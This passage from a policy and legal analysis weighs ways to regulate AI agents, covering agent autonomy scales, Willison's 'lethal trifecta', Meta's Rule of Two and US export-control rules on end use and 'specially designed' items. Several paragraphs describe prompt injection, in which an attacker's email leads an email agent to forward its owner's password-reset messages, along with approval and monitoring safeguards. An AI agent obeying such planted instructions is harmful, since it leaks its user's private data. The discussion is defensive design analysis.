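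In a mediated environment, people must interpret the agent's output or act on it before it can affect the physical world. ChatGPT-3.5 could only answer its users, so it scores 2 rather than 0. This addresses the objection that a chatbot can also lead to harm, although the score does not distinguish harmless answers from dangerous ones, such as instructions for making a toxin.

Most current agents do not fit neatly into the three environments. A coding agent that deploys software to a live server acts directly, without a human intermediary, but it handles no physical objects and the server is not a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude with tools a 3 because it acts mainly through a mediated environment but can also affect the world more directly through software interfaces. They describe the values as rough guides that need refinement, possibly with further dimensions for speed and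 reversibility. A law based on the table would need a separate column for live digital systems.

The experts at NIST's workshop concentrated on tools. Besides the read-and-write grid, they identified several other ways to sort tools, including by function, risk, reliability, how easily someone can monitor their effects, and how much discretion the agent has in using them. Sorting by function separates tools for perceiving, such as an internet search, from tools for reasoning, such as a calculator, and tools for acting. Tools for acting range from logging in and running code to making phone calls and moving a robotic arm. A regulator could use these categories in a disclosure form, so that two companies describing similar agents would use the same words.

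Sorting by risk would be more useful for deciding which agents need a licence, because it takes into account how severe the harm could be, whether effects build up, and whether anyone can reverse them. But risk depends on the deployment as well as the tool, as NIST acknowledges. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent in a public office that classifies documents and emails the results to staff. Its designers let it read case records but blocked all changes outside the classification and dispatch process, a tactic called "tool fencing". Items it could not classify confidently went to an expert. The designers treated an email as reversible in practice, because the recipient could correct a mistake. If the agent had written directly into an official case record, it would have needed a further safeguard.

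### Permissions that are dangerous together

A list of dangerous tools would miss some agents that are dangerous because they combine ordinary tools. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending out its user's data.

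The reason is that the harness joins the user's request, retrieved emails and opened web pages into one sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. An attacker can therefore send an email asking somebody's email agent to forward the owner's password-reset messages. Willison named this kind of attack "prompt injection". It differs from the jailbreak in the Fable case, where the user tries to get around the safeguards.

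Removing any one permission stops the theft. If the agent can read the mailbox but cannot send anything out, the attacker's message may spoil a summary, but the attacker does not get the passwords. If it can read strangers' messages and send replies but has no access to private data, there is nothing to steal. If it has the private data and can send mail but reads only text from people its owner trusts, it never receives the attacker's instruction. Each permission is useful and common in office software, so a review of each tool separately could approve all three.

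Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this reasoning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs (A);
- it can access sensitive systems or private data (B);
- it can change state or communicate externally (C).

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. Including it makes the third property broader than Willison's, so the rule covers an attacker who wants to delete a database as well as one who wants to copy it. An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

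Meta's examples show different ways to comply. A travel assistant that searches the web and knows its user's private details must ask before it books anything. A research assistant can fill in forms on unfamiliar websites, but only in a browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent with access to production systems may change them without constant approval if filters keep out text from untrusted authors. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For instance, it can read the open internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

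An advantage for lawmakers is that an inspector could check much of this from an agent's connections, without testing the model. The hard part would be defining "untrustworthy". An invoice from a known supplier, for example, may contain text written by an attacker.

By 2026 a mass-market product, ChatGPT, offered a similar restriction. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which Willison described in June 2026, limits the outbound network requests through which ChatGPT could leak data, but it does not stop malicious instructions from reaching the model. OpenAI's security chief recommended it only for people at elevated risk, because it makes the product less useful.

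The exception for supervised agents is the weakest part of Meta's rule. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, which spares users most approval requests, would have blocked 89% of the harmful actions. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three of its models running in that mode.

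These results suggest that a legal requirement for human approval could be worse than an automated check. They also weaken the case for a fixed limit of two, which Meta intended to apply only until models could reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if an attack succeeded. Removing a permission in advance works even against an attack the evaluators did not think of.

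### The three deployments under two schemes

The law firm's document assistant, the software company's coding agent and the military targeting component are classified differently under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale and Meta's Rule of Two. Neither group assessed these deployments, so the table applies their definitions.

| Deployment | Efficacy | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Document assistant | 2: people read its answers and decide what to do | A and B: it reads outsiders' letters and private files, but cannot change or send anything. It may run unsupervised. |
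| Coding agent | 3 or more: it makes lasting changes to live systems | B and C: it may run unsupervised if filters exclude untrusted text. If it reads public bug reports, it has all three properties and needs supervision. |
| Targeting component | 3 while officers decide on strikes, and 4 if strikes follow automatically | A and B if it reads secret files and material an enemy may have planted. It also has C if sending a list to other software counts as changing state. |

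The targeting component belongs with the coding agent or above it on the efficacy scale, because its output can have grave and lasting effects. Under the Rule of Two, it could fall into the same class as the document assistant, depending on how one reads "change state". The component only sends a list, which the planning software then acts on. Meta's properties describe the agent's own inputs and actions, so they cover integration only if an action is defined to include what other systems do with the output.

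The two schemes also treat the civilian agents differently. If the coding agent reads only trusted inputs, it satisfies Meta's rule, but one mistaken command could still take down a service that customers depend on. The rule addresses prompt injection, and Meta warns that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. If the law firm let its assistant email summaries to clients, the assistant's efficacy would hardly change, but it would have all three of Meta's properties. An instruction planted in an opponent's letter could then cause it to send out confidential files.

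Lawmakers would therefore have to decide which harm they want to prevent before choosing a classification scheme. Meta's rule is a reasonable basis for a duty to protect private data from hijacked agents, but a rule meant to prevent accidents or misuse in dangerous settings would need a criterion closer to efficacy or the Playbook's deployment context.

### Who proposes a legal rule

Most of these schemes do not propose laws. Willison advises users and developers, Meta offers engineering guidance, and NIST's categories are a voluntary vocabulary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel provide scales on which others could base regulation, but say that researchers still need consistent ways to measure them. Stix and colleagues address policymakers, but offer a checklist and general recommendations, not a statutory duty with penalties. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificate is closer to a legal instrument,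 since a government agency could issue it, but they do not propose a law requiring one.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue on legal grounds that policymakers should change their approach, because the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that its developer and deployer have distinct roles. All of these assumptions hold less well for an agent that acquires tools after its release. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework called Autonomy Under Law Architecture, points out that technical schemes can link an agent to a user or deployer but do not record the legal authority by which somebody granted it access. This problem grows when an agent works across several organisations, each with its own rules about who may approve what.

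A statute would also have to decide who is responsible for a connection. For the coding agent, this is fairly clearly the software company, which chose the credentials and can withdraw them. With a Dots agent, OpenAI supplies the connector and a subscriber switches it on, perhaps without realising that the new account completes a dangerous combination. The statute could make the supplier responsible for the combinations its product allows, and a business responsible for any it assembles itself. Both duties would require software that reliably enforces permissions, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of user permissions, found almost no such enforcement in the five commercial agents it examined.

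## The case for controlling by end use and end user

Two agents can have the same model, tools and permissions and still serve very different ends. Suppose each can search published papers on rocket propellants and run simulations on a rented computer. One works for a university that launches weather rockets, the other for a government that is secretly building missiles. An official could test the model and check every credential without learning which agent was which. People who want the law to control agents by end use and end user start from this problem. They can add that American export law has dealt with it for more than thirty years without listing every useful product.

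Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, but a bomb-maker can mix it with fuel. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) uses this example to argue that potential misuse does not by itself justify strict export controls. Lists cannot anticipate every harmful use, and they may restrict items that do more good than harm. A rule based on purpose avoids both problems. It does not restrict the law firm's document assistant or the software company's coding agent, however capable their model is. It still applies to a missile programme that uses a weak model with very few tools.

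### Rules for items on no list

The United States created its "catch-all" controls in the early 1990s, for products that were widely available but still useful for making missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter who finds that a product is not on the Commerce Control List therefore has more to do. BIS tells exporters to go through the end-use and end-user prohibitions in Part 744 of the EAR and decide whether any of them applies to the planned transaction. These are the main ones for AI:

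| Purpose or user | What needs a licence |
|---|---|
| Nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons activities | Any item subject to the EAR |
| Military uses and users in Russia and Belarus | Any item subject to the EAR |
| Military uses and users in China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela | Only items on a separate list |
| Military-intelligence uses and users in China, Russia and several other countries | Any item subject to the EAR |

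BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines its terms broadly. It counts a national police force as a military end user, along with any company whose work is meant to support military uses.

Whether the exporter needs a licence for the targeting component depends largely on which country's army wants it. If the Russian army wants the model, the exporter needs a licence whatever the model is. If the Chinese army wants it and the model is not on any list, the exporter doesn't need a licence under the general military rule. The exporter does need one if the customer is the Chinese army's intelligence arm, because BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers any item subject to the EAR. The French and Indian armies do not appear in any of the military rows.

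### What an exporter has to know

All of these prohibitions depend on the exporter's "knowledge" of what the customer will do with the item. What a developer knew while designing it matters for a different test. Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, writing in 2023 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explain that an exporter "knows" of a prohibited use if it is certain or highly probable. An exporter who deliberately avoids the facts also counts as having known them if the item goes to such a use.

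Exporters must also look for "red flags", meaning anything abnormal in a transaction that points to a prohibited use, user or destination. An example is a request for help with heat shields for re-entry vehicles from a customer who claims to make furniture. The exporter has to resolve the suspicion before going ahead.

BIS can also supply the knowledge itself, through the "is informed" letter that it used against Fable and Mythos in June 2026. Under the military rule, BIS may tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of military use. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give this notice to an individual company. They may give it by telephone but must follow up in writing within two working days. If a shipment is already on its way, the company must stop it until the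 company has a licence. Companies that receive no letter must still follow the general rules.

CSET applies this to AI with a hypothetical case. A foreign company plans to transfer an American model, which is not on any control list, to another company abroad. BIS suspects that the recipient will use the model to develop a missile. BIS can inform the foreign company that the transfer now needs a licence, and would then probably refuse one. The foreign company does not have to know anything about missiles, because BIS makes the judgement for it.

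### Helping as well as exporting

The prohibitions described so far apply when somebody exports an item or transfers it abroad. This makes them weaker for AI, because published weights are outside the EAR and BIS has long held that remote use of a hosted program is not an export. A separate rule covers the conduct of "US persons", a term that includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anybody in the United States. US persons need a licence to "support" nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, or military intelligence in named countries. The rule exempts some countries for nuclear and missile work but applies worldwide for chemical and biological weapons.

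The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* defines support to include performing any "contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such a use. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) clarified that the rule applies even if the items involved are not subject to the EAR. An American engineer who fine-tunes a freely downloadable Chinese model for a biological weapons programme therefore needs a licence, which BIS must refuse if the help would make a material contribution. An AI company that knowingly ran a hosted agent for such a programme would be performing a service for it, even if the company had exported nothing.

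This is the strongest part of CSET's argument that export law already reaches AI. Weinstein and Wolf also think the rule avoids the constitutional objection to restricting publication, because it regulates what people do rather than the information they release. That seems right for an engineer who builds a system for a customer. It is less obvious for a company whose whole service is answering questions, since a court might treat the answers as speech.

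The rule lets BIS give notice that it requires a licence for anything that "could involve" support for the prohibited uses, and BIS has used this power broadly. In October 2022 it relied on those words to restrict Americans from helping make advanced chips in China, partly because the chips could improve military data analysis through AI. Weinstein and Wolf leave open whether chipmaking belongs under the same authority as nuclear weapons.

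American support for ordinary foreign armed forces remains a gap in these controls. In December 2022 Congress let BIS regulate American support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service". BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed to use some of that power, but the text in force in August 2026 still mentioned only military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, along with the chip restrictions. The ITAR fill part of the gap, because an American needs the State Department's authorisation to help a foreigner develop, produce or use a listed weapon, even if the help involves an AI system that is not itself controlled. Neither regime might cover an American who used a published model to build a face-search agent for a foreign police force.

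According to CSET, export law also does not cover foreigners abroad who use foreign items outside American jurisdiction, or activity inside the United States that involves no foreign person. Nor does it cover AI development by someone who does not know that the work could support such weapons and has not been told so by BIS.

### The rule on rented chips

The newest American control of this kind depends on who uses a service. Companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to receive advanced American chips, a requirement that BIS (2026) repeated in guidance in May. But they could still rent computing time on chips that a data centre in a third country had bought lawfully, because BIS's advisory opinions on remote use also covered computing capacity.

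BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that opening. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer over several such sites.

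The licence requirement also covers later changes. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and takes on a large Chinese customer two years later, it needs a licence then, even though no chip has moved. Data centres that had such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to keep serving them. BIS will consider each application on its merits.

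BIS achieved this without declaring remote use an export. The controlled item is still the chip, and the customer's identity determines whether supplying it needs a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the new rule considerably narrows the opinions on remote use but does not entirely overturn them.

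The rule controls users more than purposes. A data centre that supplies enough computing power to a Chinese hospital group needs a licence, even if the hospitals use it only to read X-rays. Purpose matters for the exemption covering commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, which BIS does not consider the same kind of threat. BIS probably chose headquarters and ownership as criteria because they are easier to check than intentions. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion rule and removed 4E091, the category for model weights, from the control list. By December 2026, the United States had ended its general control on the weights of powerful models and was controlling who could rent the chips to train and run them.

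### Millions of unknown users

A knowledge standard suits a seller with a few large customers. A company that sells agents by monthly subscription may have millions of customers and know little about most of them beyond an email address and a payment card. If one of them gets an agent's help to design missiles, the company has probably broken no catch-all rule, provided it did not know and did not deliberately ignore the evidence.

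Armed forces can also adopt a commercial model without telling its maker. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) describes how contractors and armed forces adapt general-purpose models for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. One contractor, Primer Technologies, advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from publicly available material. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue that an adversary could do the same because commercial models are so widely available, and they know of no reliable way to prevent it.

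Khlaaf and colleagues also complain that AI policy has concentrated on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected the targeting systems that armies already use. They were criticising compute thresholds and restrictions on weights, but the catch-alls have a similar bias, because their broadest prohibitions concern weapons of mass destruction, while a targeting agent usually falls under military rules that name only a few countries. Their own proposals include keeping personal data out of training sets and perhaps separating military systems from commercial models. Both would move control back towards the model and its training data.

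Defenders of end-use controls reply that sellers can learn more about their customers, and that BIS already requires some of them to do so. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* reports that in January 2025 BIS gave chip factories extra duties to investigate, because it feared that some chip designers were misstating the performance and intended use of their designs. A year later it relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China, but only for exporters that met strict conditions, including customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Under the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, an exporter who cannot work out how much of a foreign company belongs to listed military users must also resolve that red flag or apply for a licence.

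These checks are practical for a factory or a data centre, where one contract may be worth millions of dollars and both sides employ lawyers. A provider could not run them on every $20 subscriber. It could reserve them for large accounts and for agents with unusual access, but a missile designer may need only an ordinary account, which would go unchecked.

BIS could instead hold providers strictly liable, regardless of what they knew. It did this to FedEx, which did not know what was in each parcel it carried, and the courts upheld the decision. Cremean reads the case as showing how broadly the government interprets knowledge, and concludes that nearly all American AI could be subject to the catch-alls because most of it has foreseeable uses in war. That conclusion goes too far, because strict liability requires no knowledge, whereas the military rule applies to an exporter who knows that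 an item "is intended, entirely or in part," for a military use. If a foreseeable use were enough, the rule would cover every general-purpose model, regardless of its intended use.

Monitoring is the more promising reply for hosted agents. The provider's computers process every request, and classifiers like those Anthropic added to Fable can flag a conversation about warheads without anyone knowing who is asking. Once staff have seen the warning, the company has a red flag to resolve. A provider that monitors closely will therefore acquire more knowledge, and more legal duties, than one that barely looks, which gives providers a reason to monitor less. The rule against deliberate avoidance of knowledge weakens that incentive but may not remove it. Monitoring also works badly against a customer who breaks a weapons project into harmless-looking tasks, and the provider cannot monitor an army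 that runs downloaded weights on its own network.

### Purpose and integration

Integration describes how a system is built, while end use describes its purpose. The two are easy to confuse in a case like a targeting component, which is both built into a military system and meant for war. But a missile designer who asks an agent questions in a chat window has a prohibited end use and no integration. A relief agency and an army might also both connect an agent to satellite images and flight-planning software. Their systems could be identical, even if the agency uses its system to find stranded families and the army uses its system to find targets.

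The EAR's definition of "military end use" combines both ideas. It covers "incorporation into" an item on the US Munitions List, which is close to a test of integration. It also covers anything that "supports or contributes to" the development, production or operation of such items, which can include an agent that is not connected to any other system.

The two approaches require different evidence. An engineer can establish integration by reading network diagrams and tracing the output through the system. An investigator needs contracts, messages and the customer's identity to establish purpose, which may change while the system stays the same. If an army took over the relief agency's system and used it to look for targets, the end use would change, but an engineer who inspected the connections again would find them the same as before.

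## How export law decides when a general-purpose part becomes a military item

An exporter of aircraft parts has to know which rules cover a part before considering who the customer is. No list could name every pump, bracket and program inside a fighter, so both American export control regimes list the aircraft and add a paragraph for anything "specially designed" for it. Entry 9A610.x on the Commerce Control List, for example, covers parts specially designed for military aircraft without naming any of them. The definition of "specially designed" matters only where an entry uses the term. An entry that describes an item purely by its features applies regardless of what the item's designers intended.

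The ITAR and the EAR define "specially designed" in nearly the same way (eCFR, *Specially designed*; BIS, *Definitions of Terms*). BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describe both definitions as "catch-and-release". One half catches a wide range of items, and the other releases some of them. A release removes a part from only one control-list entry, so another entry may still cover it.

### What the definition catches

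An item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions that a list entry describes. One example in the ITAR is a small craft that carries swimmers underwater and is built to dock with a submarine.

BIS uses a garage-door opener to illustrate the limits of "specially designed." One Commerce entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage-door opener also sends an encoded signal that makes another device act, and somebody could use it to trigger a charge. But it isn't specially designed for that purpose, because it works only at short range and its encoding is simpler than such equipment usually needs. A transmitter with a longer range, encoding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps would meet the definition. BIS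 looks for a "direct and proximate causal relationship" between an item's properties and the controlled function. This part of the definition comes closest to a capability test, but the mere possibility of misuse does not satisfy it.

The definition also covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" a listed item. Under the ITAR, the listed item must be on the US Munitions List. Under the EAR, it can be on that list or the Commerce Control List. A component is useful only together with a larger product, while an accessory makes the product more useful but isn't necessary, like the grass bag on a riding lawnmower. The definition sets no minimum importance for these items, so it covers a bracket as well as part of a radar.

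BIS explains that parts and software needed this broader catch. Neither the catch nor the releases apply to finished products and materials. A complete vehicle is judged only on whether its properties are peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance.

### What the definition releases

A part or program needs to meet only one of the conditions for release. The ITAR have five, and the EAR have a version of each plus a sixth.

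Under the ITAR, the State Department can release a part by ruling that it falls under the EAR. Under the EAR, either a State Department ruling or a Commerce classification on which Commerce, Defense and State have all agreed can release a part, but it must place the part in an entry that does not use the words "specially designed", or in EAR99.

Screws, bolts, washers, springs, wire, solder and a few similar items are never specially designed, even if a manufacturer developed a bolt for one missile and made it from an unusual alloy. The government avoided a general exception for "insignificant" parts because it wanted objective criteria, so a trivial part missing from this short list needs some other release.

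**Equivalence.** The definition releases a part that has the same function, the same performance capabilities and the same or equivalent form and fit as one used in an uncontrolled product that is or was in production. Under the ITAR, a product counts as uncontrolled if the Munitions List does not enumerate it. Under the EAR, neither the Munitions List nor the Commerce list may enumerate it, unless it is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest level of control on the Commerce list. A part shared by a fighter and a military truck on the Commerce list could therefore be released from the ITAR but remain controlled under the EAR.

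**Development for both kinds of use.** A part can escape control if its developer knew that it would be used in both controlled and uncontrolled products. The ITAR require one of those uses to be outside the Munitions List, though it might still be military, while the EAR require one to be in an uncontrolled or very lightly controlled product.

**Development for general purposes.** This release covers a part or program whose developer had no knowledge that it was for a particular product, such as the F/A-18 fighter, or for a type of product, such as aircraft. A company that designs a valve for all aircraft, civil and military, does not qualify because it has a type of product in mind. It must rely on the release for both kinds of use instead.

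BIS's guidance makes the boundary less clear. BIS pointed to the general-purpose release when asked about a part developed for machine tools, medical equipment and aircraft, although the developer seems to have had those three types of product in mind. BIS may think that several unrelated types amount to a general purpose, but it only repeated the release's condition in its answer.

The sixth release, found only in the EAR, covers parts developed exclusively for EAR99 products, or for both EAR99 products and products controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. It matters because some of these anti-terrorism entries use the words "specially designed", including one that covers parts for certain tractors. A gasket developed for both those tractors and ordinary pick-up trucks would qualify for the release.

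### What the developer knew and wrote down

The releases for both kinds of use and for general purposes, and the EAR's sixth release, all depend on what the developer knew. To claim any of them, a company needs documents from the time of development that together establish this knowledge, such as early design papers, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. A company without such documents cannot use these releases, however plausible its account of the design.

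"Knowledge" means much the same in the ITAR as in the end-use rules, and includes awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts. A developer therefore cannot qualify for the general-purpose release by refusing to ask what its largest prospective customer builds. If it learns during development that an air force will probably use the part in a particular fighter, it also needs evidence of a planned use outside the Munitions List.

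For these releases, only knowledge during development counts. BIS says that a part's first use and main market do not matter. A company that genuinely planned for civilian sales, and documented that plan well, could sell nearly all its output to air forces without losing the release. A competitor's identical part, sold to the same customers, could remain controlled because the competitor had planned only for military sales or had discarded the records of its plans.

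Equivalence limits this unfairness because it doesn't require design history. BIS says that even a part originally developed for a more strictly controlled item can qualify. Someone selling a component designed twenty years ago may not know what its developers intended, but can still show that the same component is used in basic consumer goods that are in production. Then both competitors' parts fall outside the "specially designed" entry, whether or not the sellers have design documents.

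### The fuel pump

BIS uses the example of a fuel pump to explain equivalence. The pump is already used in an aircraft that is in production and controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and a manufacturer then changes it for a military aircraft.

In one version, the manufacturer alters the pump only to fit the space available, and it pumps fuel exactly as before. A part is "equivalent" if its form has changed solely for fit, so the military version keeps the release. In the other version, the manufacturer also uses stronger materials so that the pump can work at a higher pressure. This changes its performance, so it is no longer equivalent.

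The stronger pump could still qualify in other ways. The table gives BIS's two versions, then three more assessed under the EAR definition and guidance.

| What happened | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer reshapes a lightly controlled aircraft's pump to fit a military aircraft | Released | Only the fit has changed |
| The manufacturer also strengthens it to pump at higher pressure | Not released as equivalent | Its performance has changed |
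| The stronger pump later goes into a lightly controlled aircraft that is in production | Released | It now matches a part in such an aircraft, and its original purpose does not matter |
| A manufacturer plans a new pump for both kinds of aircraft and keeps the papers | Released | The documents show development for both uses |
| A manufacturer plans a new pump for both but keeps no papers | Not released yet | It must wait until a lightly controlled aircraft with the pump is in production |

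Old documents may not cover an improved product. Under both regimes, a product stays "in production" if later work only improves its reliability, lowers its cost or enhances its features. A new version that changes basic performance or capability goes back into "development" until it enters production. Lexaris' *Purpose and Definitions*, a copy of the ITAR's general rules, adds that development includes modifying an existing design. The maker of the stronger pump would therefore need evidence of what it intended when it strengthened the pump.

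These terms also apply to software. The form of a program is its design, logic flow and algorithms, and its fit is its ability to connect with a controlled item. Its performance capability is how effectively it performs its function. Both regimes define "equivalent" only for a "commodity", which excludes software, but BIS's guidance applies the same standard to programs. The standard is harder to apply to software because a manufacturer can measure a pump's pressure before and after a change, but can't as easily tell whether a change to an algorithm serves only to connect the program to something else.

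### Which list comes first, and who decides

Exporters must go through the lists in a fixed order. They first look on the Munitions List for an entry that specifically describes the item, then check the list's catch-all paragraphs, which cover specially designed parts. A specific entry takes precedence over a catch-all. If either covers the item, exporters do not need to check the Commerce list, according to CustomsMobile's *Commerce Control List Order of Review*.

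If the item is not on the Munitions List, the exporter checks the "600 series" of the Commerce Control List, which covers military items that used to be on the Munitions List and others that are on an international munitions list. The exporter then checks the rest of the Commerce list, and anything still unlisted is EAR99. An exporter may have to apply the "specially designed" test three times, once under the ITAR and twice under the EAR, a process that BIS notes is nicknamed "cascading review". Many parts that are not controlled under the ITAR turn out to be specially designed under the 600 series.

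Exporters normally do all this themselves, and they have to get it right. According to the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* on fire-control and imaging equipment, only a commodity jurisdiction determination officially resolves which regime applies. BIS can tell an exporter which Commerce entry fits an item, but the exporter cannot rely on that classification as proof that the item falls under the EAR.

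Anyone unsure whether the Munitions List covers an item can ask the State Department for a determination without having to register first. According to the eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, State consults Defense and Commerce and considers the item's form, fit, function and performance, along with other information such as the history of its design, development and use. State gives a preliminary response within ten working days. If it has not made a final determination after 45 days, the applicant may request expedited processing, but the rule sets no deadline for that determination. An applicant who disagrees with the result can appeal to a Deputy Assistant Secretary, who must answer within 30 days, and then to an Assistant Secretary.

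The State Department estimates about 300 requests for a ruling a year in its *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026). It generally accepts them only from the original manufacturer or an authorised representative, because the manufacturer usually knows the part's development history. Several members of the public objected that this prevented them from using the procedure to report exports they thought illegal, and the department told them to submit a tip instead. Companies that build another manufacturer's part into their own products may also need that manufacturer's cooperation to obtain a ruling, or must explain why they could not get that cooperation.

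A buyer's plans have little effect on whether a part is classified as a military item. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (1999), the intended use of an article after export was "not relevant" to whether the ITAR applied. The current rule is slightly less strict, because intended use is not a factor "by itself" and the State Department can consider how customers have used a product in the past. But a listed military part stays on the list even if a civilian buyer promises to use it peacefully.

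State can also bring an unlisted article under the ITAR, with little regard to its design history, if the article provides a critical military or intelligence advantage. It considers the article's function and performance, and how other countries control such articles. The eCFR text does not list the developer's purpose among these factors. This power is closer to control by capability than anything in the "specially designed" test, and it would let State act before anyone had written a suitable list entry.

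### Parts inside larger products

Under the ITAR, a listed military part stays controlled after it is built into an unlisted product, unless the regulations provide otherwise. Lexaris reproduces this principle, which is often called the see-through rule. The rule has no exception for small or cheap parts. If a company installs a listed military sensor in a civilian survey aircraft, anyone exporting the aircraft also exports the sensor and needs State's approval for it, unless an exemption applies.

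The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a rule revising the Munitions List, explains that being an improvised bomb does not by itself put a device on the list. Some improvised bombs contain listed parts, and those parts remain subject to the ITAR.

The regulations make an exception for some military aircraft parts. The T700, a helicopter engine, is on the Munitions List, but Commerce licenses it once it is installed in a military aircraft under Commerce's control. In all other circumstances, such as when a company ships one as a spare, the engine remains under the ITAR. Integration alone changes which department licenses the engine. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* call such parts "see-through carve-out" items.

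The EAR treat most mixed products more leniently. A foreign-made product that contains controlled American parts may fall outside the EAR if those parts make up a small enough share of its value. The limit is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few heavily restricted countries, such as Iran and Cuba.

Suppose a French company makes a $100,000 survey drone containing $20,000 of controlled American parts. The American share is 20%, so the company can ordinarily send the drone to Brazil without the EAR applying, but not to Iran. If it cuts the controlled American parts to $8,000, the share falls to 8%, and under the general rule the drone is outside the EAR for every destination.

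The minimum share does not apply in several cases. One is 600-series parts in products going to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A single such part then keeps the whole drone under the EAR, much as a listed part keeps it under the ITAR. Another is foreign encryption technology that incorporates certain American encryption technology.

The percentages also apply to foreign software that incorporates controlled American software, but a company that re-exports the American software separately cannot use them. If the American software is bundled with foreign hardware, the exclusion covers only software that is EAR99 or controlled solely for anti-terrorism reasons. Foreign technology mixed with American technology can also qualify once the company files a one-time report.

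Companies make these calculations themselves. For software and technology, they must keep a record of their method and should note whether they used market prices or production costs. The resulting percentage is clear, but it is based on price, which is a poor measure of what a part contributes. For example, an army can want a drone because of its cheap guidance chip, even though the expensive airframe may make no military difference.

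### What the 2013 reform replaced

The present test dates from October 2013. Before then, the ITAR used much vaguer wording. The 1999 Code of Federal Regulations referred to an article "specifically designed, developed, configured, adapted, or modified for a military application" that also had significant military or intelligence applicability. "Adapted" and "modified" would describe BIS's fuel pump even if the manufacturer had only reshaped it to fit.

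The aircraft category of the U.S. Munitions List used to cover any generic part specifically designed or modified for a military item, whether or not the part helped the United States keep a military advantage. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013) replaced this with a "positive list" of specific kinds of part that still warranted State's control. It kept a catch-all for parts specially designed for government technology demonstrators and for a few aircraft with stealth features, including the B-2 and F-35. Other parts specially designed for military aircraft moved to the Commerce Department's new 600 series. The change was meant to separate the Munitions List more clearly from Commerce's list and limit it to what the arms-export statute required.

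Some companies worried that a catch-all for named aircraft would also cover parts those aircraft shared with others. The State Department answered that correct use of the "specially designed" definition would prevent this. In an example on the current Munitions List, a part common to the F-35 and the older F-16 falls outside this catch-all, while one common only to the F-35 and F-22 may fall within it. The exporter of the F-16 part still has to check the rest of the Munitions List and then the 600 series, because the part may be controlled as a military item there.

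The reform left some disputes over what counts as military. One company wanted folding wings taken off the list because somebody had developed a commercial version, although nobody had sold it. Another wanted thrust vectoring, which steers an aircraft by redirecting its exhaust, taken off because of a patent for using it on commercial aircraft. State rejected both requests because commercial potential was not enough without actual commercial use. Companies also asked for a "bright line" between the two lists for drones, but State accepted none of their proposals. It concluded that the technical capabilities of drones specially designed for military use made it impossible to separate the critical systems from the rest.

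One commenter asked the State Department to define even the word "armed," in case the list covered aircraft carrying water cannons or paintball guns. The department found that dictionaries agreed on the word's meaning and did not add a definition.

### Underwater vehicles listed by size and endurance

A positive list can avoid questions about the developer's intentions by describing the physical item. For example, since 15 September 2025 the State Department's Munitions List has covered any uncrewed, untethered underwater vessel that has a gross weight rating above 3,000 pounds and is designed to operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles.

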